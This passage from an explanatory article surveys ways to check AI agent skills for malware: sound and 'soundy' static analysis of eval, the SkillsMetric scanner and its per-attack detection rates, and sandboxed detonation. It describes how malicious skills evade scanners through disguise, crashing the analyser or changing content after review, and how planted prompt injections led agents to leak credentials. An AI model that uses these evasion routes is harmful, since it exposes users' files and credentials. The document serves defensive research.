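Generated code can also generate more code. If x is the string "eval(x)", eval(x) calls itself without end. Arceri and Mastroeni therefore limit how deeply the analyser follows such calls. The deepest nesting they saw in real malware was three. Beyond the limit, the analyser can either assume that anything may happen, which is sound, or treat the remaining calls as doing nothing.

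Their language has assignments, tests, loops and eval, but no functions or objects, so the theorem doesn't yet cover an ordinary script. But the problem it addresses is common in malware. They examined 192 JavaScript malware samples from 2017 and found that at least 53% called eval. Their analysis detected 121 such calls, and in every one the program had built the argument by manipulating strings.

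### Soundiness

Arceri and Mastroeni call an analysis that continues past the limit "soundy". A soundy analysis handles most of a language soundly but deliberately leaves out a few features that are too hard to analyse or would take too many resources. They write that most analysers for dynamic languages either ignore eval or rewrite only its simple uses.

When a soundy analyser raises no alarm, this proves that the program has no violation only if the program uses none of the features the analyser omits. That guarantee is useful to developers checking their own code, because they know which features it uses. It is much less useful to someone checking a stranger's skill, because an attacker can read the list of omitted features and use one. The analyser can restore the guarantee by raising an alarm at every omitted feature, provided it recognises them all. A text search isn't enough for that,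 because some of the malware that Arceri and Mastroeni examined also disguised the call to eval.

Mopsa, a research platform based on abstract interpretation, is one candidate for checking Python, the language of many skill scripts. According to *Try-Mopsa* (2025), it supports C, Python and a small language of its own. That list does not include shell scripts, although malicious skills often act through shell commands. According to *Abstract interpretation of Michelson smart-contracts* (2022), Mopsa's Python analyses cover types, values and uncaught exceptions. A script in which Mopsa finds no uncaught exception may still upload a file. Mopsa's modular design would let a developer add access levels as a further domain, but the new domain would need a correct rule for every library function that can reach the disk or the network.

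Coverage of Python was also incomplete a few years ago. *An Executable Structural Operational Formal Semantics for Python* (2021) describes running Mopsa on test programs written for a different purpose. Mopsa gave neither a pass nor a fail on 292 of them, and 153 of those runs ended in an internal error, while four programs contained syntax that it did not support. According to the paper, this is not an ideal way to compare an analyser with a formal definition of a language, and Mopsa has developed since. An internal error does not make an analyser unsound, because the analyser gives no verdict. But a marketplace would have to treat the error as an alarm, or an attacker could get a skill accepted by making the analyser crash.

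### SkillsMetric and attacks without structural traces

Most skill scanners look for signs of an attack, with no claim of soundness. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured which attacks leave such signs. Their test set has 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones. The harmless skills came from SkillMD-138K, a collection of 138,133 real skills, and 400 of the harmless skills included their accompanying scripts. Of the malicious skills, they made 199 by inserting an attack into a real harmless skill, wrote 50 from scratch, and added 17 to cover particular attacks such as social engineering.

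SkillsMetric gives each skill a score from 0 to 100, calculated in five stages with different weights:

1. **Patterns (0.15):** more than 50 regular expressions search for dangerous commands and paths, adjusted for the length of the text.
2. **Statistics (0.20):** measures such as entropy look for encoded or encrypted content.
3. **Data flow (0.30):** the scanner looks for a chain in which a script reads something sensitive, transforms it and sends it out.
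4. **Imports (0.15):** it looks for unusual combinations of software packages.
5. **Declared purpose (0.10):** it compares what SKILL.md claims with what the code does.

A skill gets 5 extra points if two stages other than the statistics stage raise suspicion, and 10 if three or more do. Chen and colleagues flag a skill if it scores at least 25. They set the weights by hand and chose the threshold from the scores of real skills, 95% of which were below 17.

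| Attack | Skills | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **In code** | | |
| Data theft | 28 | 92.9% |
| Payload hidden by steganography | 28 | 92.9% |
| Payload hidden by RSA arithmetic | 28 | 89.3% |
| Plain dangerous command | 29 | 82.8% |
| Payload hidden by XOR encoding | 19 | 68.4% |
| Other encoded payload | 29 | 44.8% |
| Running a binary file | 19 | 42.1% |
| Running a remote script | 29 | 27.6% |
| **On the host system** | | |
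| Resource abuse | 6 | 66.7% |
| Persistent backdoor | 11 | 63.6% |
| Changes to the environment | 9 | 22.2% |
| Destruction of files or permissions | 11 | 0% |
| **In meaning** | | |
| Supply chain attack | 2 | 100% |
| Social engineering | 3 | 66.7% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 41.7% |
| Attack split between modules | 3 | 33.3% |

Several rows are based on very few skills. None of the 11 destructive skills was detected, but the upper Wilson limit on the detection rate is still 26%. These skills were missed because their attacks call ordinary library functions to delete folders or change permissions. They send nothing over the network, import nothing unusual and contain no encoded text, and commands like `rm` are too common in harmless skills to score highly. The weights contribute to some of the other misses, because a skill that triggers only the pattern stage can score at most 15, however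 dangerous its commands look, and so never reaches 25.

The paper reports precision instead of a false positive rate, but the rate can be calculated from its figures. SkillsMetric caught 166 of the 266 malicious skills, a recall of 62.4%. Its precision was 63.4%, so it must have flagged about 262 skills. About 96 of those were false alarms, which is 4.8% of the 2,000 harmless skills. Five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn, gave nearly the same recall but a precision of 89.4%. That would mean about 20 false alarms, or 1%. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also report an AUC of 0.93, meaning a randomly chosen malicious skill scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time.

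In the full collection, SkillsMetric flagged 2,414 skills, or 1.75%. This scan covered only the SKILL.md files, so scripts could not trigger alarms. If the same 1.75% applied to the 1,600 harmless test skills without scripts, they would account for about 28 of the 96 false alarms. The other 68 would come from the 400 skills with scripts, a rate of 17%. This rough estimate suggests that the low figure for the collection depends on leaving out scripts. Chen and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring skills in the collection and found mostly legitimate security tools, such as skills for penetration testing. They still call the 1.75% a lower bound on the prevalence of risky content, which holds only if "risky" includes such legitimate tools.

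Chen and colleagues conclude that static analysis works for attacks that leave structural traces, such as an unusual mix of bytes or a flow of data to the network, and fails for attacks that use normal code for a bad purpose. Their results don't fully fit this division. Remote scripts, binary files and encoded payloads are all attacks in code, yet SkillsMetric missed more than half of each. A sound analyser would raise an alarm for these whenever it couldn't determine what the script would run.

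Static analysis can also detect that code deletes a folder. A sound analyser of file access would report that the script can delete the user's projects folder, which is a violation if the skill never declared it. As with the backup and the theft, the code doesn't show whether the user wanted the deletion, but the 0% result applies mainly to scanners that score how suspicious code looks, not to static analysis in general.

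Language models made different mistakes from the static scanner. Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills in an isolated environment with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude recognised the threat in 84% of the skills that ran a binary file, twice the static scanner's rate. It recognised only 56% of the skills with a steganographic payload, while the static scanner detected 93%. A planted credential leaked in 1 of 150 runs with Claude and 12 of 236 with Gemini. Chen and colleagues call the comparison between the models preliminary because each received a different set of skills.

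They also acknowledge that inserted attacks may be easier to find than those of a determined attacker. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology disguised real malicious skills without changing what they did, and the better disguise got more than 90% of them past every scanner tested, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. Content can also change after a review. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports a security firm's claim that its harmless test skill reached about 26,000 agents while relying on material the firm could still change.

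### Rejecting code that cannot be analysed

A marketplace could refuse any script that contains an operation its analyser cannot resolve. It would then refuse the disguised notes script whether op is "post" or "skip". It could ask the author to name the operation on line 3 without accusing them of anything.

The burden this rule puts on honest authors depends on how often they write such code. Arceri and Mastroeni say that most uses of eval have an argument known in advance, so a tool can replace the eval with the code it would run. None of the 121 calls they detected in malware had such an argument. Refusing only the calls that a tool can't replace should therefore affect malware more than honest scripts. However, some honest developers obfuscate their programs to protect them from copying, and they would have to publish readable code or stay out of the marketplace.

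Protection based on cautious estimates sometimes denies people information they should be able to use, and Cohen argued that systems protected this way become less and less usable for sharing. The only policy he considered provably safe was complete isolation.

### Languages in which code can use only what it receives

Another option is to change the language so that an unresolved operation can do less. In a capability-safe language, a program can use a resource only through a reference to it, and it cannot turn a string into a reference. It can get references only by receiving them at the start, creating new objects, or being passed them by objects it can already reach. By induction over the steps of a run, a program can never reach the network if none of its initial references leads there.

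Suppose the disguised notes script runs in such a language and starts with only one reference, which lets it read notes.txt. The analyser still can't determine op, but whatever op is, the script can only read notes.txt. The rule for line 3 can therefore return (READ, NONE) instead of (WRITE, WRITE), which removes the false alarm without analysing decode. If op is "post", the call fails because the script holds no reference to the network.

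Ordinary Python does not work like this, because any script can import a networking module by name. Existing scripts and the libraries they use would need rewriting. The requirement may be easier to meet for code an agent writes for a single task, since there is no old code to preserve. Somebody also has to decide which references to give the code, and the backup and the theft described earlier need the same ones.

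A restricted language can still allow programs to generate code. Lester, Ong and Schäfer's *Information flow analysis for a dynamically typed language with staged metaprogramming* proposes analysing languages with more principled forms of code generation than eval. In staged metaprogramming, a program builds new code from code fragments rather than arbitrary text, so an analyser can examine the structure of each fragment before the program runs. Developers would again have to give up the JavaScript or Python they already use.

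### Limits enforced while the code runs

When line 3 of the disguised script runs, op has a definite value, so a run-time check like the one Metere applies to tool calls can refuse "post" and allow "skip". This avoids both the false alarm and the upload. If the runtime stops any undeclared access at line 3, the analyser's rule for that line only has to cover declared accesses. The analyser can then prove that the whole script stays within its declaration without determining the value of op.

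This works only if no access bypasses the runtime. The check also happens while the code is running, so it can stop a script partway through. For example, a backup script might delete yesterday's copy and then attempt an upload that its author forgot to declare. The runtime would stop the script at the upload, leaving neither the old copy nor a new one.

A marketplace can instead run each skill in isolation before accepting it and watch what it does. Help Net Security describes one such system, SkillDetonate, from the same Hong Kong researchers. It caught 97% of attacks in an artificial benchmark and 87% of real malicious skills, with a false positive rate near 2%. Each skill took about two and a half minutes, several times as long as a static scan. Like any trial run, it misses an attack if the agent skips the instruction that would start it.
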